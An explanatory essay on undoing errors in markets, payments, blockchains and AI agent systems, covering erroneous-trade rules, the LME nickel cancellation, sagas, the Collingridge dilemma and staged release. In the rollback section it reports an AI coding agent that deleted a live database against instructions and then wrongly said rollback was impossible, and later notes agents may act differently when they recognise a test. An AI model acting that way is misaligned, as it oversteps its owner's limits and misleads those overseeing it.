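Caps don't stop every harmful action, so some mistakes have to be corrected afterward. People can undo an action without having predicted it, but someone has to notice the mistake in time and have the power to reverse it. By the time they do, other people have often acted on what happened. Stock exchanges and banks have long dealt with this problem, and designers of AI agents are beginning to face it.

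### Cancelling a clearly erroneous trade

US exchanges can cancel a trade if its price is obviously wrong, for instance because someone typed $4 instead of $40. FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers, applies a similar rule to off-exchange trades in listed shares. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* compares the price with a reference price, normally the price of the last trade before the disputed one. Outside normal trading hours, a trade is clearly erroneous if it is at least 20% away from the reference price for shares up to $25, 10% for shares up to $50 and 6% for more expensive ones. If a share last traded at $40, FINRA would normally cancel a sale at $36.00 that evening but let one at $36.01 stand. If the disputed trades involve 20 or more securities and happen within five minutes, the threshold is 30%.

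A senior FINRA official decides, usually within 30 minutes of learning about the trade and at the latest by the start of trading the next day. The losing side can appeal, unless FINRA made the decision jointly with an exchange.

The deadline has to be short because a trader who had a week to decide could keep a purchase if the price rose and call it a mistake if the price fell. Under FINRA's *11891. General*, just saying that a trade was a mistake may not be enough to cancel it.

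During normal trading hours, cancellation is now mostly a fallback because the Limit Up-Limit Down bands usually prevent trades at absurd prices. FINRA (2022) narrowed its cancellation rule accordingly, and can now review a daytime trade mainly when the share has no price band or the band has failed.

There were no such bands on 6 May 2010. Many market makers had to keep offers in the market at all times, and some did so with stub quotes, offers at prices so bad that they never expected anyone to accept them. When the real buyers left, sell orders reached the stub quotes. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. The exchanges and FINRA later cancelled trades made at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the cut-off was typically 10%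 to 20% when only one or a few securities were involved.

Nobody had announced beforehand that the cutoff for cancelling trades would be 60%. For a share priced at $40 at 2:40, the cutoff was $16. An investor whose stop order sold at $15.90 got the shares back, while another who sold at $16.10 had to accept that price, even though the share was soon worth about $40 again. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many trades at badly depressed prices stood.

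Uncertainty about the cut-off also discouraged people from buying. *Reinventing History on Bad ETF Trades* (Nadig, 2015) gives the example of a firm that trades exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. When the firm buys 50,000 shares of an ETF, it usually sells a hedge at the same time, often the shares in the basket, so that it doesn't matter whether the market rises or falls. Suppose it buys the ETF at $10 and sells the hedge at $25 per ETF share, locking in a profit of $15 a share, or $750,000. If the exchange then cancels the ETF purchase because $10 was too low, the firm still has to buy back the hedge. If prices have recovered to $40 by then, it loses $15 a share, or $750,000.

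A firm that fears a cancellation will leave it with only one side of a position will stay out of the market just when sellers most need buyers. Traders told investigators that this risk was one of the things they considered that afternoon. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) concluded that unclear cancellation rules had made traders more uncertain. If the price threshold for cancelling trades is announced in advance, the firm can avoid purchases that might not stand, but the cheapest shares will still be unattractive to buy.

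### The nickel trades of March 2022

On 8 March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled about $12 billion of nickel trades. The lawsuits that followed left an unusually full record of how it reached that decision.

A nickel producer can sell futures to fix the price of metal it will deliver later. If the price rises, the futures lose money at once, and the producer has to deposit more money, called margin, long before it is paid for the metal. The London Metal Exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, collects these deposits through its members because it guarantees every trade. Sellers who can't afford the margin have to buy futures to close their positions, which raises the price further and is known as a short squeeze. The Financial Conduct Authority later concluded that very large positions held mainly off the exchange, where the LME couldn't see them, had been the biggest cause of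 the price swings.

Nickel closed at $28,919 a tonne on 4 March, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised fears about supply. By the evening of 7 March it was around $50,000. Before going home, the LME's managers decided that the market was still orderly.

Trading reopened at 1 a.m., with only relatively junior staff in Hong Kong on duty. The LME had price bands, which rejected trades too far from recent prices, and traders kept asking the staff to let their higher-priced trades through. At about 4:49 a.m., with nickel at $60,000, the staff switched the bands off. Nobody had trained them to treat genuine trades as a possible sign of disorder. Their email alerts went to mailboxes that nobody monitored overnight. The price had reached $101,365 by 6:08 and was about $80,000 at 7 a.m.

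Matthew Chamberlain, the LME's chief executive, woke at about 5:30 and could find no news that explained the rise. At $80,000 a tonne, members would have to deposit another $19.75 billion by 9 a.m., and LME staff expected at least five of them to default. The LME stopped trading at 8:15. At 9 a.m. Chamberlain and at least 24 colleagues met online for 52 minutes to decide what to do about that morning's trades. *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange*, a High Court judgment by Swift and Bright (2023), sets out the options discussed at the meeting.

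- They could let the trades stand and calculate margin from the new prices. Everyone who spoke rejected this because the prices came from a disorderly market, and it also risked multiple defaults.
- They could let the trades stand but calculate margin from the previous day's closing price. The head of LME Clear objected that this could leave the clearing house holding too little money.
- They could change the prices of the trades. This seemed unfair, since people might not have traded at the new prices.
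- They could cancel the trades.

Nobody could say when trading had stopped being orderly, so Chamberlain went back to the previous day's close, which he regarded as the last known good state. The LME cancelled every trade since midnight, including those from the first hours, when the price was still far below its peak.

Shortly before the meeting ended, a new calculation showed that the second option would have required only $750 million of extra margin. That weakens the argument that cancellation was the only way to avoid a wave of defaults, although the head of LME Clear thought some members might still fail to pay. His objection was also serious, because if nickel had really been worth $80,000 a tonne, the clearing house would have held deposits based on a price of about $50,000, and a seller's default could have left it short by about $30,000 a tonne. But the LME and LME Clear are profit-making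 companies with the same ultimate owner, and they were deciding whether trades that LME Clear guaranteed should stand.

Elliott Associates, a hedge fund, and Jane Street, a trading firm, sued over the cancellation. Elliott said it had lost $456 million in profits, and Jane Street put its loss at $15 million. The LME argued that it had the power and a duty to cancel, according to Insurance Journal's *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades* (2023). Its rules allowed it to cancel any trade "where the Exchange considers it appropriate", and everyone who traded there had accepted those rules.

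The High Court ruled for the LME on all grounds in November 2023. The Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024, and one judge called the price movement "a once in a generation event", according to Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*. The appeal court accepted that Elliott's agreements counted as property but held that they had been subject to the LME's power to cancel from the start, according to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025, and three other groups of traders then dropped their claims, which are listed in the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review*. The courts decided whether the LME had acted lawfully, which is an easier test to meet than whether it chose the best option.

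In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, its first fine against a UK exchange. The fine was for inadequate controls, including those on the price bands, not for cancelling the trades. The managers who cancelled the trades didn't know that their own staff had switched the bands off until around 9 March 2022.

The LME has since introduced a daily limit of 15% on price moves. Nickel's previous close was about $50,000, so this limit would have stopped it from trading above about $57,500 that morning. According to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025), the LME points out that the FCA did not find that price bands could have prevented the underlying disorder. That is fair, since a band wouldn't have removed the positions behind the squeeze. But it would have led to far fewer disputed trades at extreme prices and given the managers more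 time.

### Taking back a payment

Shoppers have more time than traders to reverse a transaction. A cardholder who never received a television can dispute the payment with the bank that issued the card. In a chargeback, that bank takes the money back from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence such as proof of delivery, and the card network settles disputes the banks can't resolve. If the shop has gone bankrupt, its bank usually bears the loss, so it has a reason to be careful about which shops it accepts.

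The law also protects people from payments they didn't authorise. In the United States, a customer whose debit card is stolen generally loses at most $50 if she tells her bank within two business days of finding out. This protection usually doesn't cover a customer who sends money herself because a fraudster tricked her.

The UK has required banks to reimburse most such victims since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, though the customer may have to cover the first £100. Victims can be reimbursed even if the fraudster has already spent the money. In that case the reimbursement is a compensating action, meaning a new payment that offsets the original without reversing it.

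Systems for very large payments, such as CHAPS in the UK and Fedwire in the United States, make a payment final as soon as they credit the receiving bank. Suppose Bank A pays Bank B £500 million, and B uses the money to pay Bank C. If A could take its payment back that evening, B might be unable to cover what it had already paid C. Every bank would have to hold incoming money until the risk had passed, and payments throughout the system would slow down.

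A sender can still ask for money back after a payment is final. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay lenders to Revlon, a cosmetics company, about $8 million in interest but sent them nearly $900 million. Some lenders returned their share, while others kept about $500 million. A judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, and an appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, more than two years after the transfer. The payment system could finalise the transfer quickly because deciding who deserved the money was left to the courts.

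### Reversal without an authority

The LME could cancel trades because everyone there had accepted its authority. Ethereum, a public blockchain, has no such authority. Thousands of computers run by different people keep its ledger of who owns what, and a change takes effect only if those people adopt it.

In 2016 investors put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the blockchain. The program paid out withdrawals before it updated the investor's balance. On 17 June an attacker exploited this to withdraw the same money repeatedly, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth over $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from moving this ether out of a separate account for about four weeks.

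Ethereum's developers used those weeks to write new software that would transfer the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted it on 20 July. A minority kept running the old version because they believed nobody should be able to rewrite the ledger. Two currencies have existed ever since, and the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, does not include the transfer.

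This reversal needed a waiting period, money that was still in one place, and a large majority that agreed on who had been wronged. A population of AI agents on the open internet might have none of these.

### Erasable, compensable and irreversible actions

| Type of action | Examples | What the owner can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erasable | A draft nobody has read, an edit to a file with a saved earlier version, an order that hasn't traded | Restore the earlier state |
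| Compensable | A purchase, a payment, a booking | Offset it with a return, a repayment or a cancellation fee |
| Irreversible | A published medical record, a disclosed trade secret, a parcel of medicine that someone has taken | Limit further harm and perhaps pay for it |

An action can become harder to undo within minutes. The sender can cancel an email until it leaves the server, and some email services offer an "undo" button by holding each message for a few seconds. Once a colleague has read the email, the sender can only send a correction. The owner of a leaked password can replace it, but that doesn't undo whatever a thief has already done with it.

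The table is a better guide than transaction size for designers deciding which of an agent's actions should require approval. Buying a $2,000 laptop that the shop will take back carries less risk than sending a free message containing a customer's diagnosis. Existing limits on retail brokers' agents partly follow this logic, since a customer can sell unwanted shares, at some cost, but may never recover money sent to a stranger's account.

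### Rollback and compensation for AI agents

The simplest way to undo an agent's work is rollback, which means restoring a snapshot, a copy of the data saved at an earlier moment. Rollback also removes everything else that happened after the snapshot. If a shop saves a snapshot every hour and an agent corrupts the order database at 2:50, going back to the 2:00 copy loses 50 minutes of genuine orders. The LME's return to the previous day's close had the same drawback. If the shop also keeps a log of individual changes, it can reapply the good ones after the rollback.

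In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells programming tools. He had told the agent not to make changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive announced that the company would separate live databases from those used in development. An agent that could also delete the backups could have made the loss permanent, so backups need to be kept where the agent can't reach them. It also helps if the owner doesn't rely on the agent to find out what can be restored.

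Rollback works only on data the owner controls. Suppose an agent refunds a customer $80 and the shop then restores an earlier copy of its database. The shop's records no longer show the refund, but the customer still has the money, and another agent might pay it again. Someone has to reconcile the restored records with those of banks, suppliers and customers. In the foreword to the Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI*, Bryan Zhang similarly argues that a firm has recovered from a cyberattack only when its service is running and people can trust its data and transaction records again.

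When an action can't be rolled back, an agent can use a saga, a method that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987 for long-running database jobs. The designer splits the job into steps and writes a compensating action for each. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. An agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't find a car would cancel the hotel and then the flight. This doesn't fully restore the original situation, because the traveller may still pay a cancellation fee and another guest may have been unable to book the room in the meantime.

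The order of the steps matters. If the trip also needs a visa with a non-refundable $200 fee, the agent should apply for the visa only after finding the flight, hotel and car, where the consulate allows this. If the car is unavailable one time in ten, applying first would waste an average of $20 per trip.

In 2024 Shishir Patil and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed software called GoEX that applies these ideas to AI agents. Users often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, so GoEX lets the agent act and then offers an undo. The AI model can propose the reverse of each action, such as deleting a message it has posted, but it can get the reverse wrong. If an action can't be reversed, GoEX limits the damage by restricting what the agent can access. Undoing works better for a wrongly sorted folder than for a change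 to security settings, because the user may not notice a problem with the settings until someone breaks in.

Even when an action can be fully undone, someone must first notice the error. Reid and colleagues observe that software mistakes tend to surface quickly because other programs can test the result. In long-term planning or legal work, an early error may go unnoticed while every later step builds on it.

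### When other agents have already acted

Suppose a supplier's agent publishes a price of $12 for a part that should cost $120. A retailer's agent orders 1,000 at that price and advertises them at $20. A builder's agent buys 600 from the retailer and bases a contract bid on the low price. A rival retailer's agent sees the advertisement, cuts its own price to $19 and sells 300 parts that cost it $110 each.

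Twenty minutes later the supplier notices, corrects the price and cancels the order. This undoes the first step and saves the supplier $108,000. But the retailer still owes the builder 600 parts at $20, and if it has to buy them elsewhere for $120, it loses $60,000. The builder's bid also still stands, and the rival has lost $27,300 without dealing with the supplier.

A saga could in principle undo the chain in reverse order. The builder would withdraw its bid, then the retailer would cancel the builder's order, and then the supplier would cancel the retailer's. This requires a list of everything that happened and the power to reverse each step. One company might have both for its own agents, but here four companies each know only part of the chain, and the builder has no reason to give up a bargain. Reid and colleagues describe the general problem that, as agents cross organisational boundaries,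 controls move out of reach of the company that deployed them.

Stock markets deal with a small part of this problem by coordinating cancellations. When an exchange cancels trades, FINRA generally cancels others made at similar prices and times, so that the same mistake is treated the same way wherever it occurred. The ETF trader's hedge may still remain in place, because its price was never wrong.

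The longer a mistake circulates, the more actions have to be undone. If each affected agent passes the mistake on to two others within a minute, more than 1,000 new agents act on it in the tenth minute alone. Halting or delaying the chain early therefore makes the mistake far more practical to undo.

### Who pays for the undo, and who authorised the purchase

If people can reverse their mistakes for free, they have less reason to avoid them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose checking an agent's order costs $100 and prevents a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss. An owner who would bear the loss should check, because the check prevents $200 of losses on average. An owner who can cancel the order for free will skip the check, even though cancelling hurts the other party.

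Regulators have kept this in mind when dealing with faulty trading programs. After Knight Capital's error in 2012, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by at least 30%, and Knight had to bear its other losses. The £100 that UK fraud victims may have to pay serves a similar purpose. An agent marketplace could charge the owner of a faulty agent for the costs that a cancellation causes others, but it would have to work out those costs, and some would be easy to miss, such as the rival's loss in the example of the $12 part.

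People may also disagree about whether an AI agent made a mistake. If a customer gives someone the means to make electronic payments, US rules generally treat that person's transfers as authorised, even those that go beyond what the customer wanted, until the customer tells the bank to stop allowing them. If the same principle applies to software, an agent that buys the wrong television has made an authorised purchase, and its owner has to rely on the shop's returns policy.

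The signed mandates in AP2 would settle some disputes, because they show whether an agent spent more than its user approved. They would also make it harder for a user who regrets a purchase to blame the agent. They help less if the agent buys the wrong thing within its limit, or if a fraudulent website tricks it into paying for concert tickets that don't exist. The ticket fraud resembles the frauds that UK banks have to reimburse, except that the fraudster deceived a program and the customer may have known nothing about the payment. Breeden counts the handling of such disputes among the biggest open questions about payments by agents, along with how a user can properly consent to many transactions at once.

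## Why does control get harder as the effects become known?

Changing an automated system can take decades once thousands of firms rely on it. David Collingridge, a British researcher who studied how societies manage technology, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, change has become slow and expensive. People now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

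One of Collingridge's examples is the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, changing the design and use of cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. According to Collingridge, a British royal commission of the time worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. By the time everyone could see the damage, people had arranged their towns and working lives around cars.

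### How a technology becomes entrenched

Collingridge argues that control gets harder because technologies come to depend on each other, so changing one means changing many others. To replace petrol, a country also has to replace engines and filling stations, and mechanics have to learn new skills.

Money already spent also makes the older technology harder to replace. Suppose a refinery makes fuel for $50 a barrel, $20 for the building and $30 for running it, while a cleaner fuel would cost $45 in total. If neither plant existed, investors would choose the cleaner fuel. Once the refinery is built, closing it saves only $30 a barrel, which is less than the cleaner fuel would cost. The refinery's workers and shareholders will probably also lobby to keep it open.

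Routines, sunk costs and the need to coordinate also make standards hard to change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that these often contribute more to lock-in than technical superiority does. The rules for passing email between computers date from the early 1980s and didn't require senders to prove who they were. Engineers later added checks against forged senders, but a provider that rejected all mail without them would have lost many genuine messages. Google and Yahoo didn't begin requiring these checks from bulk senders until 2024.

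Forecasts can entrench a technology too. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow and fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they build extra power stations. Consumers then use the plentiful electricity, which makes the forecast look correct.

### Choosing mistakes that are cheap to correct

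*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable. He had little hope of better forecasts, so he advised people to choose options they could correct. Croy describes four overlapping criteria for such options, as do Genus and Stirling.

- A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and put it right at little cost.
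- A system is controllable if someone can change its course in time and cheaply. Collingridge called the cost of applying a remedy the control cost.
- A choice is flexible if it leaves other options open.
- A choice is insensitive to error if getting it wrong makes little difference to the final result.

Power stations illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a utility expects to need another 1,000 megawatts. It can build one large station for $5 billion or twenty 50-megawatt stations, one after another, for $300 million each. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost $1 billion more. If demand stops growing after 400 megawatts, the utility can stop after eight small stations and will have spent $2.4 billion instead of $5 billion.

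### What the option to withdraw is worth

Suppose a new system has a 60% chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 40% chance of causing a harm of 200. If nobody can withdraw it, its expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so it's better not to release it. If its operator can withdraw it as soon as it proves harmful, at a total loss of 20, the expected value rises to 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52, even though the system is just as likely to be harmful.

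If withdrawal costs C, the expected value is 60 − 0.4C, which is negative when C exceeds 150. If C exceeds 200, withdrawing costs more than living with the harm, so the expected value is back at −20.

Economists have studied irreversible decisions since 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published papers on them. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but it can't restore a valley it has flooded. If the government expects to learn more in the meantime, it should count the loss of that choice against flooding now, even if it doesn't mind taking risks.

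The longer a harmful system goes undetected, the more entrenched it becomes and the more it costs to withdraw. Suppose withdrawal costs 20 at release and the cost doubles every year as other firms build on the system. If people discover the harm after two years, withdrawal costs 80 and the expected value of releasing the system was 28. If they discover it after three years, withdrawal costs 160 and the expected value was −4. These figures exclude the harm done before discovery.

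They also assume that whoever can withdraw the system bears the harm. A company that suffers only 10 of the 200 in harm has no financial reason to pay 20 to withdraw the system.

Croy's main criticism is that flexibility costs money, and people can't tell how much to buy without some forecast of the harm. Collingridge thought people could judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it would interact with its surroundings. But if the harm in the example were 30 instead of 200, the system would be worth 48 even without the option to withdraw it, which would add only 4. A developer who paid 10 for that option would have wasted money. Croy therefore recommends that a society develop some corrigible options without insisting that all its options be corrigible.

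Croy is right that Collingridge's approach needs some prediction, but a rough idea of how severe the harm would be may be enough. A hospital can know that publishing its patient records would be very harmful without knowing which agent might do it, or why.

### Which choices about AI agents are already hard to change?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is a shared format that AI models use to find and operate outside tools. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) calls it the predominant protocol for agents, and *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) reports more than 1,000 community integrations.

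MCP spread because it saves programmers work. Connecting 20 agent products to 1,000 tools separately would take 20,000 connectors, but with a common format each product and each tool needs only one, or 1,020 in total. The format is also hard to replace, because an incompatible new version would require up to 1,020 updates by companies that have no authority over one another. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) compares MCP to dynamic linking, in which a program uses shared code while it runs. A careless change to the shared code can break every program that uses it.

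According to *Governance Gaps*, MCP's designers focused more on what an agent can do than on how agents should interact. Suppose regulators later want every request to identify the owner whose spending limit it counts against. Adding an optional field for this would be easy, but making it compulsory would be much harder, because the first tools to reject requests without it would turn away most of their users, as the first strict email providers would have done.

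Still, software is easier to replace than roads. Two formats can run side by side with software translating between them, and AI models can write much of the new code. MCP also makes it easier to switch AI models, because an owner can keep the same tools.

Other standards seem less settled. IBM and Google released rival protocols for communication between agents in March and April 2025, and US and international standards bodies have begun their own work. The FIDO Alliance is still turning AP2's payment mandates into standards, and people still confirm most payments themselves. Changing who controls the spending limits would therefore probably be far easier now than after millions of shops have installed the system.

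Firms' dependence on AI may be harder to reverse than any protocol. A company that hands its customer service to AI agents but keeps its staff in other jobs can give them the work back within days. If it has dismissed them, it has to hire and train replacements. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is quickly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks.

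If governments wanted to restrain advanced AI, society's dependence on AI would be difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are easy to copy. Those of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. A harmless model's weights are just as hard to recall, so publishing weights is probably the least reversible choice that developers made in 2025 and 2026.

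Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Not everyone shares his view of the danger, but his argument for acting early is about keeping options open and doesn't require complete agreement about the risk. He wants governments to track AI chips now, at what he considers a relatively small cost, so that they could still restrain development later. Since nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, he thinks waiting for a clear signal could mean acting too late.

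### Is the dilemma overstated?

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, thinks history refutes the strongest version of the dilemma. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he argues that new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. An engineer who has never seen a new engine can still work out what burning its fuel will release. Most of the big successes in controlling environmental and safety risks over the previous forty years involved familiar harms like this.

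Parson also thinks people have more power later on than the dilemma suggests. Rules usually lag behind, but as a harmful activity grows, it becomes easier to convince people that it needs controlling, and inventors find cheaper ways to do it. Lead in petrol was one of the harms in Collingridge's own example. Companies began adding it in the 1920s, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Late control was possible, but it took about a century to complete, and people were breathing lead in the meantime.

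Some risks were hard to understand at any stage, yet people controlled them well. Collingridge regarded nuclear power as an especially strong case of his dilemma. Parson counts nuclear power and aviation as successes, because a few competent organisations run the equipment and have built several layers of protection into it. He concedes that a few decades without many deaths can't prove that a rare catastrophe is unlikely, and that late control works only if nothing collapses irreversibly in the meantime.

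He thinks risks remain hard to manage when people discover a new way something causes harm, or when the harm depends heavily on how people respond to the technology. He says the same of technologies, such as AI, that are so loosely defined that rules easily miss their target.

AI agents combine features of easy and hard cases. Market supervisors already know about feedback loops and programs that all sell at once. But agents have many owners, who can use them for almost anything. That makes them closer to Parson's hard cases than to a few dozen nuclear plants. Croy similarly points out that most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. People could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than those of a petrol car in 1908.

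### Approval, free experiment or resilience

Supporters of approval before release want to act while change is still easy and few people have an interest in preventing it. Approval can also prevent irreversible harms. Parson would accept some early controls on high-stakes technologies even when knowledge is poor, provided regulators can tighten or loosen them as they learn more. He would also give expert bodies more authority over such rules, though he accepts that this raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

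Supporters of free experiment, sometimes called permissionless innovation, reply that people learn what a technology does mainly by using it, and that nobody sees the benefits of products that regulators blocked. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, give the example of encryption. Fearing its use by criminals, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself a way to read private messages. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. Because the government could correct its mistake, the example also slightly supports early controls that are adjustable.

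Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms spread across the early internet, people mostly responded by repairing software faster and paying those who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. Preventing the spread of AI models, by contrast, relies on a single barrier that one technical advance could break. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence and says it must become central. The three were announcing a research organisation that will work on resilience, so they have a stake in the idea.

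To compare these approaches using the earlier example, suppose a test before release catches half of all harmful systems and never rejects a good one, while resilience halves the harm from 200 to 100.

| Expected value | No safeguard | Test before release | Resilience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can withdraw the system | −20 | 20 | 20 |
| Withdrawal costs 20 | 52 | 56 | 52 |

The test adds 40 if nobody can withdraw the system but only 4 if withdrawal is easy. If running the test subtracted 10, it would be worth doing only in the first case. This favours requiring approval for things like publishing a powerful model's weights, and allowing free experiment, perhaps after a small trial, with an agent that sorts its owner's email. Resilience adds nothing in the bottom row only because the example assumes immediate withdrawal. In practice withdrawal takes time, and resilience would limit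 the damage meanwhile.

The evidence for resilience is thin, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet's defences came only after a painful period in which 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also admit that the US government is poor at the coordination that resilience requires. Most of their examples involve people deliberately misusing AI rather than agents accidentally causing problems together.

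Resilience would partly mean being able to manage without the agents. A hospital could keep enough trained staff to schedule operations by hand and have them practise for a day each year. This would limit the harm from a failure and keep the agents easy to withdraw. But the hospital would have to pay those staff every year, and managers looking for savings would be tempted to cut them after a few years without a failure.

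## What can trials, sandboxes and staged release reveal?

Collingridge wanted people to discover mistakes while they are still easy to correct. A trial can help, because a system with a few hundred users is much easier to withdraw than one with millions. But people use the words "trial" and "sandbox" for four different arrangements.

- In a staged release, real users get the real system, a small group at a time, and the developer checks for problems before each enlargement.
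- In a simulated market, programs trade with invented money, and nobody outside gains or loses anything.
- In a bounded agent economy, AI agents do real business with each other, but its designers restrict what crosses into the rest of the economy.
- In a legal sandbox, a regulator lets a firm try out a product under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules.

### An update sent to every machine at once

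CrowdStrike is a US company whose security software runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file that the software used to recognise some new kinds of attack. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the economic effects were broad because many large organisations use CrowdStrike.

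CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The rules in the file had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In every earlier file the 21st field had held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules needed that value, so the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases missed the fault because they also had a wildcard in that field.

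CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The small files skipped these stages because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't received it yet but didn't fix those that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing those by hand.

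Releasing the file to a small first group would probably have exposed this fault, because it crashed machines soon after they loaded the file. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 8,500 machines and waited a few minutes, it would have seen them go offline and avoided about 99.9% of the crashes. It now sends each file to a small test group, called a canary, and then to progressively wider rings of customers, pausing between rings to collect data. But computers in the last ring wait longer for protection against new attacks.

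A developer can also give a model first to the people who can use early access to prepare for its wider release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations, so that they could use it to secure their software. They had about two months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. The public model has safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. But the first stage probably revealed little about misuse, because organisations repairing their own software have no reason to attack anyone else's.

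### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose a developer runs an agent n times and nothing goes wrong. If each run has a probability p of failing and the runs are independent, the probability of a clean trial is (1 − p)^n. By convention, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If an agent completes n independent runs without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to −ln(0.05)/n for large n, or about 3/n. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the agent could still fail once in 1,000 runs. At that rate, if a million people each used it once a day, it would fail about 1,000 times a day. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million runs without a failure.

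The same formula helps set the size of a ring. If a fault affects one machine in 1,000, a ring of 100 machines will miss it about 90% of the time, and a ring of 3,000 about 5% of the time.

Before July 2024, CrowdStrike had released four rules of the same type without trouble. With only four successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 53%. The rules had presumably run on millions of machines, but those machines all loaded the same four rules, so they weren't millions of independent tests of the next one. The fault appeared only when a rule used the 21st field, which none of the four did, so even a thousand more like them would not have revealed it.

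Tests of AI agents can have the same weakness. If 1,000 runs cover only ten different tasks, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the developer has only ten independent results. The upper bound on the share of tasks the agent fails would then be 26%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent runs. The bound is even less reliable if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test.

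### Why small trials miss errors that spread

The 3/n bound describes how often an agent fails, but not how many other agents fail because of it. Suppose an agent with a wrong price has a 5% chance of passing it on to each trading partner. In a small trial where each agent has two partners, one error causes 0.1 further errors on average. Those cause another 0.01, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.1 errors, including the first. As the release grows, each agent gets more partners.

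| Partners per agent | Further errors caused by each error | Average total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 24 | 1.2 | No limit |

With 24 partners, the average number of new errors grows by 20% each round and exceeds 9,000 in the fiftieth. Growth continues until the error has reached every agent it can or someone intervenes. If the number of further errors each error causes follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2, about 69% of errors still die out by themselves. The developer might therefore see a few errors die out harmlessly after the full release and conclude that the system is safe.

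The agent is the same in every row of the table, so testing it more thoroughly on its own wouldn't reveal the danger. A developer could get some warning by tracing which errors caused which. The average number of further errors that each error causes rises steadily with the number of partners, whereas the average total number of errors looks tolerable until shortly before the threshold.

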